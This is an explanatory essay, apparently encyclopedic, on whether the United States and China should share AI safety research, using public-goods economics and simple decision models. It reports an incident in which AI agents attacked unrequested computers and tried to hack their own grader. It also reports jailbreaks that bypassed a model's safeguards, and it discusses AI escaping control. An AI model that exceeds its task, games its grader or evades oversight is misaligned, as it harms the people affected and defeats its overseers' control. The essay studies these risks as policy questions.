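# Sharing AI alignment and safety research between rival states

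## What safety research is, and what sharing it with a rival would mean

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems do what their developers intend, to test them for danger, or to limit the harm they can cause. Sharing it with a rival state means giving that state's AI developers the resulting knowledge and tools. The main case is the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems.

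Supporters argue that a dangerous AI system built in one country could hurt people in all the others, so every developer able to build one should have the best methods for controlling it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines how far that makes safety a good that belongs to everyone. Critics make three main objections. First, many safety methods also make AI more useful, so a rival that adopts them may get a stronger product or weapon as well as a safer one. Second, a developer that explains its safety work may reveal what its systems can do, or other secrets relevant to national security. Third, sharing may help the rival more than the sharer (a "differential advantage") and so shrink the leader's lead.

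### Training, testing and inspecting a model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. Developers don't write the behaviour in by hand, so they need other ways to shape and check it. Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.

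The best-known alignment method is a form of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. If the raters keep preferring answers that refuse to help a poisoner, the model comes to refuse poisoners. But the same training also makes the model better at following a customer's instructions, and a model that follows instructions is worth more to a company or an army. Researchers call this a capability externality, a gain in what a system can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. RLHF is the example that Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

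Testing measures what a finished model can do. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a set of 70 hacking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. The easiest need no technical background and the hardest are problems for experts, in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Testers measure the model's ability by counting how many tasks it solves. They need separate trials of its safeguards to find out whether it would help an attacker who asked.

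Inspecting a model means looking at the numbers inside it. At a Beijing conference in 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark compared this work with neuroscience, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). A neuroscientist can record only a limited number of brain cells at a time and has to respect ethical limits, whereas an AI researcher can read and alter every artificial neuron and weight in a network. The researcher might look for a pattern of activity that appears when a model states something false, suppress it, and see whether the falsehoods stop.

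If all this work succeeded, it would produce controllable AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its developer or owner wants. Much of the unease about helping a rival's safety work comes from the possibility that the developer or owner wants something bad.

### Where the proposal came from

An early version of the idea appears in the charter that OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, adopted in 2018. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It also committed to driving "the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". The charter does not limit this sharing to particular countries. OpenAI planned to hold back more of the work that makes AI powerful while spreading the work that makes it safe.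 That plan assumes a laboratory can tell the two apart, which can be hard, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for sharing safety research in June 2023, when he spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit supported by China's science ministry and Beijing's local government. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China at the time. Altman said that China had some of the best AI talent in the world and that alignment was so difficult that it "requires the best minds from around the world", as quoted in Zheng's report, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. According to Synced, he also wanted researchers to share technical advances in safety more widely "while respecting intellectual property rights". That is a large exception, since much of what a company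 knows about safety is also a trade secret.

OpenAI's later statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), contains no promise to share safety research. Altman did expect periods in which OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious alignment problems before going further. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and say national security requires protecting the American lead, yet both call for cooperation with China on safety.

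### Four things a developer could share

People who argue about "sharing safety research" often mean different things by it, and the objections above apply to some of these more than others.

Published findings are the simplest case. A reader in Beijing has the same access as a reader in Boston to a paper that explains reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The open question is whether laboratories should keep publishing such papers.

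Safety tooling is software, datasets and models that developers release so that others can test, inspect or safeguard AI systems. Two examples are *Inspect*, from AISI, and *Project Moonshot*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both are platforms for testing models, and an international network of government safety institutes used them in a pilot testing exercise. Bucknall and colleagues think that platforms like these probably reveal nothing sensitive about a country's infrastructure. They are less sure about broader software packages for safety research, which might also speed up work on more powerful AI, though perhaps not by much because many already exist.

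Safety research also includes unpublished know-how, which a rival developer could lack even after reading every published paper. Some of it is in internal documents. The rest is tacit knowledge that people have not written down or cannot easily write down, such as which training runs went wrong and what the warning signs were, or how to word instructions for human raters so that they agree with one another.

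A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can do something seriously harmful, such as attack computer networks unaided. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) published one in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, about a Chinese model from Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China). They reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own. In simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in showing that its own safeguards are stronger. Other evidence supports the claim about the model's abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the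 Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Findings like these are an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. News that a model can break into a browser is useful both to the people defending the browser and to the people attacking it. The methods behind the findings raise a related problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, lists approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, among the most valuable things the United States and China could exchange. It also concedes that working out how to test for a capability can be close to working out how to build it. For example, to score a model on designing a pathogen, the tester needs a fairly good idea of what a successful design looks like.

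### Three ways of sharing

When a developer publishes a paper or program openly, allies, rivals and criminals can all get it, and nobody can recall the copies.

A state can also share safety technology with only one chosen rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues say this happened because both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. One of the main disputes is whether any AI safety method is as easy to separate from the technology it protects.

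The two sides can also work together. "OpenSeek", an ambitious plan published on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, proposes a single laboratory that would hire leading AI researchers from both countries. Competing companies in Silicon Valley regard the constant leaking of ideas between them as a fault, but in a joint laboratory it would be part of the purpose. Joint work is probably the best way to share tacit knowledge, since people pick it up by working beside those who have it. For the same reason, joint work is the hardest kind of sharing to keep within agreed limits.

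It also carries the danger that a malicious partner could plant a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in a system that both sides then rely on. Bucknall and colleagues list this separately from the risks of strengthening or informing a rival. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on agreed protocols and verification methods than on shared infrastructure or joint testing.

The paper also defines three terms that diplomats and researchers tend to use loosely. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared viewpoints, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but undertook no joint work. Collaboration means that several parties pursue shared goals together, as the American and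 British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested models. Cooperation is the general word for both.

One-sided sharing doesn't fit these definitions well. A laboratory that posts a paper online has made no agreement with anyone, and sharing permissive action links was close to a gift, although Bucknall and colleagues count it as cooperation. Two governments that distrust each other can easily block a joint project, but a developer in one country can learn from work published in the other without any agreement.

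### The rivals and the gap between them

A rival developer is a company or public project building advanced AI in a state that competes strategically with one's own. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights (trained parameters) of their best models secret and sell access to the models. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists all four as makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese companies work with far less hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, and American-led restrictions bar China from buying the most advanced chips.

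Since the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, the lag between open and closed models is a rough public measure of the distance between the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026. It measured the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the best open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which places models from different years on one scale of general ability. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

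A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and measuring to that date would make the lag 52 days. Willison added that Kimi ranked behind only one closed model that day on a different Artificial Analysis index. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

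The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability and keeps a separate version for hacking skills. In October 2026, Barry used the hacking version in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at about the level closed models had reached in spring. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for an OpenAI model from March, 162 and 165 for two American models from April, and 171 for the leading closed models in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison was also made before Kimi's weights were released, so it cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since.

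Other measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in early 2026. On hacking tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Chinese developers are three to seven months behind American ones, so they already build systems with the abilities that worry safety researchers. The gap is also small enough for Americans to fear that a little help could close it.

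When the non-profit SaferAI gave Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons), the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Part of the explanation may be that Zhipu lacked the knowledge to build better safeguards, which American research could supply. But no developer can enforce a safeguard on copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so a company that intends to release its weights has less reason to spend money on protections that users can remove.

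## The argument that safety knowledge is a global public good

The usual argument for giving safety knowledge to a rival developer such as Zhipu comes from the economics of public goods.

In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from using it. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), uses star-gazing as an example. One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from a neighbour's, and if a town dims its street lights, everyone nearby sees better whether or not they helped to pay. Fish in the open ocean are non-excludable but rival, because anyone may catch them but each fish feeds only one buyer. A club good is non-rival but excludable, and Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and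 academic journals as examples.

People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, so each has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding. Within a country, the government can collect taxes and buy the good for everyone. There is no world government to do this, so countries have to supply global public goods voluntarily. Blomquist and colleagues see the same problem in AI. A company pays the whole cost of making its systems safe but receives only part of the benefit, so it tends to spend too little on safety.

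### How contributions combine

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that sometimes only the largest contribution counts (a best-shot good), and sometimes only the smallest (a weakest-link good).

Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* has examples of three kinds of global public good. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of every country's emissions. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one country that succeeds saves all the others. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good, because the disease could have spread again from any country that still had it. The last naturally occurring outbreak was in Somalia in 1977, and eradication would have failed if health workers there had not contained it.

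Fighting one disease can involve two types of good. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, but knowing how to make a polio vaccine was a best-shot good. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the research behind both main vaccines, which health workers now use around the world.

AI safety divides in much the same way. Once somebody discovers the best method for detecting when a model is lying, every developer could use it. But each developer has to apply the method to its own models, and one that doesn't can cause a disaster however careful the others are. So producing safety knowledge resembles a best-shot good, while applying it resembles a weakest-link good. Blomquist and colleagues classify the work along these lines. They suggest concentrating money on breakthroughs in fields such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), while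 making sure that every country where companies develop or deploy AI has basic safety skills and monitoring. They treat common standards for assessing safety as a good that depends on the sum of efforts, since companies could otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest.

Hirshleifer found that people undersupply best-shot goods the most and weakest-link goods the least. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this. People who slack on a best-shot good can hope that someone else will do the work, but they lose out if they slack on a weakest-link good.

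Barrett is more hopeful about best-shot goods. A single country will probably supply one if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as the United States' benefit from polio vaccine did. The two views are compatible. If a discovery costs 10 and would bring the world 30 but no single country more than 8, no country will pay for it alone. American companies need to control their own models, so they would do a good deal of safety research for selfish reasons, but probably less than the world needs.

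The best shot might also come from China. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power, and expects they may make some future breakthroughs in testing and safety. The United States would then want sharing to run in both directions.

### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers are each building a system that could cause a worldwide disaster. The more careful one avoids disaster with a probability of 0.99 and the less careful one with a probability of 0.80. The world is safe only if both succeed, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.792.

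| | More careful developer | Less careful developer | Both avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.792 |
| More careful developer improves | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.799 |
| Less careful developer improves | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.891 |

If the more careful developer cuts its own risk tenfold, the world's risk falls only from 20.8% to 20.1%. If the less careful developer halves its own risk, the world's risk falls to 10.9%. Even if the more careful developer eliminated its own risk, a 20% chance of disaster would remain.

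This happens mainly because the less careful developer has more room to improve. Each percentage point of safety it gains adds 0.99 of a point to the world's safety, only slightly more than the 0.80 added by the same gain at the other developer. If both developers were already at 0.99, sharing would achieve little, so the argument depends on a real gap in safety between them.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two developers' failures are independent, which they may not be, especially if the developers share methods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI systems built from the same template might all have the same flaw in their controls. In this example, though, the assumption makes little difference to the chance that both developers avoid disaster. However much the failures overlap, that chance starts between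 0.79 and 0.80 and rises to between 0.89 and 0.90 when the less careful developer improves. Overlap has a bigger effect on the chance that both fail, which starts at 0.2% if the failures are independent but could be as high as 1%. This difference would matter if one developer's working systems could help contain the other's failure.

The example also assumes that the harm crosses borders. An engineered virus would, but a faulty program for assigning hospital beds might hurt only local patients, and other countries would then have no selfish reason to help fix it. Finally, the example assumes that better protection doesn't lead the less careful developer to take more risks, and it ignores what that developer might do with a system that works as intended.

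*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, helps explain why one developer might be less careful. In Varian's model, several people maintain a computer system, and each weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of effort. In the weakest-link case, the chance that the system works depends on the smallest effort anyone makes. Nobody gains by doing more than the others, so the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all.

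With two people, person *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ to maximize *v*ᵢ*P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Here *v*ᵢ is the value of a working system to that person, *c*ᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort, and *P* is the probability that the system works. Let *P*(*x*) = 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, and suppose both people value a working system at 1 but the first has a cost of 0.1 and the second 0.3. The second person stops at 70% reliability, because more effort would cost them more than they would gain. If the two agreed on the effort that was best for them jointly, reliability would reach 80%. But if the first person could teach the second to work at a cost of 0.1, reliability would reach 90% without any agreement, and both would be better off. Safety knowledge could likewise lower a rival developer's cost of taking care. It would not make that developer value safety more, so it would help little if the developer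 hardly cares about safety.

### Lessons from climate, nuclear safety and health

Chinese and Western scientists were already using the phrase "global public good" when Blomquist and colleagues examined it in March 2025. A Chinese report on AI safety as a global public good came out at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024. That September, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". The 16 people who wrote the 2025 analysis came from institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They did not all agree with every point, and they proposed research questions rather than specific policies.

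Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the public good from the tools for providing it. On one version of the idea, the good is a world in which AI systems are safe and controllable, and no country can be excluded from its benefits. The tools include tests, technical standards and expertise, which their owners can keep private. Similarly, in climate policy, everyone benefits from a stable climate, but a company can patent a better solar panel.

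Climate negotiations suggest that countries will quarrel over who should bear the burden. Poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would stop them from industrializing, so the United Nations climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Blomquist and colleagues expect countries that use AI but don't build the most advanced systems to have similar worries if safety rules slow their access to the technology.

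After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the United States improved the safety of its own reactors, and those improvements later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety also developed from national measures into international standards. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that national rules for AI could likewise come first and serve as building blocks for international ones. That would suit rivals who are unlikely to sign a binding treaty. Sheehan, who also worked on the 2025 analysis, now recommends what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own security and the two exchange some of their methods. He opposes trading Chinese safety measures for looser American chip controls, because he thinks a government that adopts safety measures as a grudging concession won't carry them out well.

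One lesson from public health is that monitoring has to cover every country, since an outbreak in one can spread to the rest. Another is that medical knowledge has to reach patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the world had effective vaccines but failed to distribute them fairly.

### Where the label fits badly

Sharing AI safety methods with a rival country may make it more dangerous, whereas sharing a vaccine protects its people with little of that risk. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often require advanced AI or help to produce it. They think some safety work is clearly separable from this problem, such as tools for detecting harmful content, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. They find other work hard to separate, including much of alignment and anything that makes a system more reliable.

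Blomquist and colleagues put frameworks for evaluating AI on both lists, so their sorting is not firm. They also give tools for inspecting the inside of a model as an example of work that developers can separate from capabilities, though they warned earlier that better inspection might lead to more sophisticated and riskier uses. A laboratory therefore can't decide which of its papers to publish just from the claim that safety is a public good. For sensitive work, they suggest sharing it through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the main principles and withholding the details.

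They have other doubts about the label. The few companies and governments that create most of the risk may feel less responsible if safety becomes everybody's job. Companies that have to give away their safety research may do less of it. Developers can also present advances in capabilities as safety work to benefit from the label, a practice known as "safety-washing".

### Bostrom on openness about safety and openness about capabilities

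In 2017, when the leading laboratories published much of their research, Bostrom asked whether more openness would be good for the world in the long run. His answer depended on what developers were open about.

Publishing algorithms and source code narrows the gap between competitors, because they then differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom thought this dangerous near the end of a race to build extremely advanced AI. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs another six months to install and test its controls. With a large lead it can wait, but in a close race it may lose the lead to a less careful competitor. The same applies if safety measures make the system less effective, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. A six-month pause could use up the Americans' entire three-to-seven-month lead over Chinese developers.

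A competitor can use a shared method of control to make its system safer without making it more powerful. Bostrom concluded that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal much about the rest of a developer's work. He also thought that safety work might benefit more than other research from outside help. A developer soon finds out if its system can't do a task, but it can go on wrongly believing that the system is safe, and outsiders are more likely to notice the mistake.

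He made an exception for a group that cared unusually strongly about safety, which might do better without less conscientious outsiders. But he added that most groups probably see themselves this way, so the exception makes a convenient excuse for secrecy.

Bostrom was asking what is good for the world, so a government that cares most about its own position could accept his whole argument and still refuse to help a rival. His conclusion also depends on how much safety methods increase capabilities, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows that they can increase them a lot. As a rough test, Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The test is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because there is no agreed unit for safety, and a small gain in capability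 could matter a great deal to a rival's military.

### Developers can keep safety methods secret

One objection to the argument is that safety knowledge is a club good, meaning a non-rival good that its owner can withhold, rather than a public good. A developer can keep a safety method secret, just as it keeps its model's weights secret.

One reply is that secrets rarely last. Archibugi and Filippetti observe in *Knowledge as Global Public Good* that armies and companies, which often create knowledge to use against their rivals, seldom manage to keep its benefits to themselves. This supports sharing less than it seems to, because if a rival will soon learn a method anyway, secrecy protects little and sharing only lets the rival use it sooner.

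A better reply is that the objection applies to safety methods but not to their effects. Neither the Americans nor the Chinese can exclude the other from the benefits of a world without AI disasters, even if each side keeps its methods to itself. Sharing is only worth debating because methods are excludable; otherwise, rivals would already have them. Barrett makes a related point about fisheries, where a government can end open access by requiring licences. So it is more accurate to call safety knowledge a club good whose owners may have a selfish reason to share it.

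### Available knowledge may go unused

According to Barrett, doctors and governments know how to slow the spread of drug-resistant infections but do very little about it. AI developers could neglect safety methods in the same way. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, and that companies do original research partly to build the skills they need to keep up with a field. A developer with few safety researchers may be unable to use a method it has read about. Only evidence can show whether Chinese developers use published safety work.

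The campaign against smallpox shows that outside help can overcome part of this problem. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease, so other countries and international bodies contributed about $98 million. The affected countries paid about two-thirds of the cost within their own borders. Eradication then saved the United States alone about $150 million a year, more than all the outside help had cost, mostly because it could stop vaccinating.

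The comparison with smallpox eradication supports giving practical help, such as tools and training, as well as information. But smallpox was an easier case for cooperation than AI safety. Every country wanted to be rid of the disease, and the work was finished once the virus was gone. AI developers release new models every few months and have to make each one safe, often under competitive pressure to hurry.

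### A state can call its own preferences a public good

Governments disagree about what safety means. China's early AI regulations were largely meant to keep what AI systems produced and spread online from weakening the state's control of information. Sheehan thinks the United States can learn from how China registers and tests models, but says many parts of China's approach conflict with American values on free speech. A Chinese official could call the whole system safety, and an American official could do the same for standards that happened to favour American companies. Blomquist and colleagues cite critics of climate policy who argue that apparently neutral international rules can let powerful states control weaker ones.

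Barrett writes that "there is no collective preference." Peoples and governments want different things, so no authority can infer what is good for the world from a shared preference.

Supporters of sharing can answer with a narrower claim. Governments that disagree about censorship can still agree that they don't want an AI system to help terrorists make a pathogen or to escape the control of the people running it, so they have a shared reason to exchange methods for preventing those disasters. But the training that makes a model refuse to help a poisoner can also make it refuse to discuss a banned political subject, and the state that receives the method decides which refusals to train.

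## Is a rival's controllable AI better than its uncontrollable AI?

Opponents of sharing fear what China's government would do with AI systems that reliably obeyed it, but China would still have AI if the US refused to share. According to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, China will "inevitably develop advanced AI", even if its systems stay behind American ones. American safety methods can only affect whether those systems do what their owners want.

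In a September 2026 essay quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if they avoid those risks, he continued, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Sharing safety methods could reduce the alignment risks, but it would not prevent military domination and might make it more likely.

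### Reasons to prefer a controlled rival

A developer loses control of an AI system when the system acts against the developer's intentions and the developer can't correct it or shut it down. Something like this happened to OpenAI on a small scale in 2026, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

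Such a swarm would hurt Americans wherever it started. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that cyber incidents can spread through other countries, shared software and supply chains. They conclude that the United States has a national security interest in cooperating on safety even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. China has the same interest. Goldstein and Salib go further in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) and call collaboration the rational American response to China's progress.

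If the Chinese government controls its AI, the United States can also deter attacks by that AI. Suppose a Chinese system attacks the American power grid on the government's orders. The United States can threaten to retaliate, and the Chinese government can call off the attack. If the system is acting on its own, the threat is useless, because the people who would suffer from the retaliation can't stop the attack. The United States might not know that nobody ordered the attack, and might start a war over an accident.

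Agreements between rival states about AI also depend on control. According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei told CBS News that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make bioterrorism weapons. A government can keep such a treaty only if the AI systems in its country reliably refuse to help make those weapons.

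A bad government may also improve. Some authoritarian states have become freer over decades, but if people fail to control an AI system more capable than they are, they might never get a second chance.

### Reasons to fear a controlled rival

Some of the faults that make a rival's AI dangerous also limit what the rival can do with it, so helping to fix them may improve the rival's weapons. For example, a general who thinks a drone swarm might turn on its own side will hesitate to launch it, and a reliable method of control would remove that hesitation.

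A controllable AI could be a very powerful weapon. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, compares future AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A state with 100 million of these geniuses could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research, and still have 70 million for other work. He thinks a nation facing a rival three years ahead could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But the American lead is only months, so we can infer little from his comparison about what either country would gain from a lead of that size.

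Bauschard doubts that a lead in AI would turn directly into military domination, because turning a design into a fleet of drones still takes minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. China is strong in manufacturing, though, so the need for factories limits a Chinese lead less than an American one.

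Controllable AI could also help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Amodei notes that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to. He also expects AI to infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information.

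China's "zero-COVID" policy gives an idea of what limits repression today. The government restricted people's movements with phone apps and lockdowns, but abandoned the policy in December 2022 after public protests and heavy costs to local authorities. Machines that tracked and confined people cheaply would have reduced those costs, and they wouldn't have sympathized with the protesters.

If AI did make a government impossible to remove, there would be much less hope of that government improving. That could be as lasting a disaster as an AI system that nobody can stop. But anyone who prefers that the rival's AI be uncontrollable has to believe that permanent repression would be worse than losing control of the AI. That is hard to defend if the uncontrolled system might kill everyone, including the people the government represses.

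The answer also depends on whose suffering counts. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to another of Amodei's essays, objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression by the CCP. An American official who cares only about Americans could therefore consider only China's military power, while one who cares about everybody would also have to weigh repression inside a country of 1.4 billion people.

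### A decision model

A simple model can combine these arguments. Suppose an American developer is deciding whether to share its safety methods with a Chinese one. An uncontrolled AI has a value of 0, a controlled American AI has a value of 1, and a controlled Chinese AI has a value of *r*, which depends on the reader's view of the arguments above. The controlled Chinese AI is as good as the American one if *r* is 1, as bad as an uncontrolled AI if *r* is 0, and worse than an uncontrolled AI if *r* is negative.

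Sharing halves the Chinese developer's risk of losing control but makes the developer more likely to take the lead. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities.

| | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| American developer leads | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Chinese developer leads | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| American developer loses control | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chinese developer loses control | 0.20 | 0.10 |

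Assume first that only the leader's failure matters, perhaps because the leading system is powerful enough to contain all the others. The expected value is each developer's chance of leading, multiplied by its chance of keeping control and by the value of its controlled AI:

- Without sharing: 0.80 × 0.90 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.80 × *r* = 0.72 + 0.16*r*
- With sharing: 0.75 × 0.90 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.90 × *r* = 0.675 + 0.225*r*

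Sharing lowers the expected value by 0.045, because the American developer leads less often, and raises it by 0.065*r*, because the Chinese developer is more likely to lead with its AI under control. Sharing is therefore better only if *r* is more than 0.045 ÷ 0.065, or about 0.69. An American who thinks a controlled Chinese AI would be half as good as an American one (*r* = 0.5) should refuse to share, even if they much prefer a controlled Chinese AI to an uncontrolled one, because the expected value is 0.80 without sharing and 0.79 with it.

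Now assume that either developer's failure ruins everyone, whoever is ahead. The chance that both keep control is 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72, without sharing, and 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, with it:

- Without sharing: 0.72 × (0.80 + 0.20*r*) = 0.576 + 0.144*r*
- With sharing: 0.81 × (0.75 + 0.25*r*) = 0.6075 + 0.2025*r*

The gain from sharing is now 0.0315 + 0.0585*r*, which is positive for any *r* above about −0.54. Sharing can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who thinks a controlled Chinese AI would be worse than an uncontrolled one, because a Chinese failure would also destroy what the Americans had achieved. With sharing, the American developer leads less often, but the chance that it leads and nobody loses control rises from 57.6% to about 60.8%.

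Whether a rival's controllable AI is better than its uncontrollable AI therefore doesn't settle whether to share safety research. In one version of the model, sharing may not be worthwhile even if the controllable AI is much better, while in the other it may be worthwhile even if the controllable AI is worse.

The results also depend heavily on how much sharing helps the rival take the lead. The next table keeps every other number the same and shows how high *r* must be for sharing to be worthwhile.

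| Chinese developer's chance of leading after sharing | Only the leader's failure matters | Either failure ruins everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | above 0 | above −4.0 |
| 0.25 | above 0.69 | above −0.54 |
| 0.30 | above 0.82 | above 0.09 |
| 0.40 | above 0.90 | above 0.50 |

If sharing safety research doesn't affect the race, it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a controlled Chinese AI is even slightly better than an uncontrolled one. If sharing doubles the Chinese developer's chance of leading, it is worthwhile only for people with a fairly favourable view of a controlled Chinese AI, even when either side losing control of its AI would ruin everyone.

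A trailing developer's loss of control over its AI probably matters as well as the leader's, but it might not ruin everyone. The trailing developer's system could start a pandemic or take over much of the internet. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones.

The model leaves out several things. The Chinese developer might take more risks once it had better safety methods, a possibility that formal models of racing examine. Experiments on whether safety methods make AI more capable could help estimate how much sharing would change each side's chance of leading. The model also leaves out the possibility that China would share its own methods in return, which would lower the American developer's risk and make sharing more attractive.

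### Amodei on working with China

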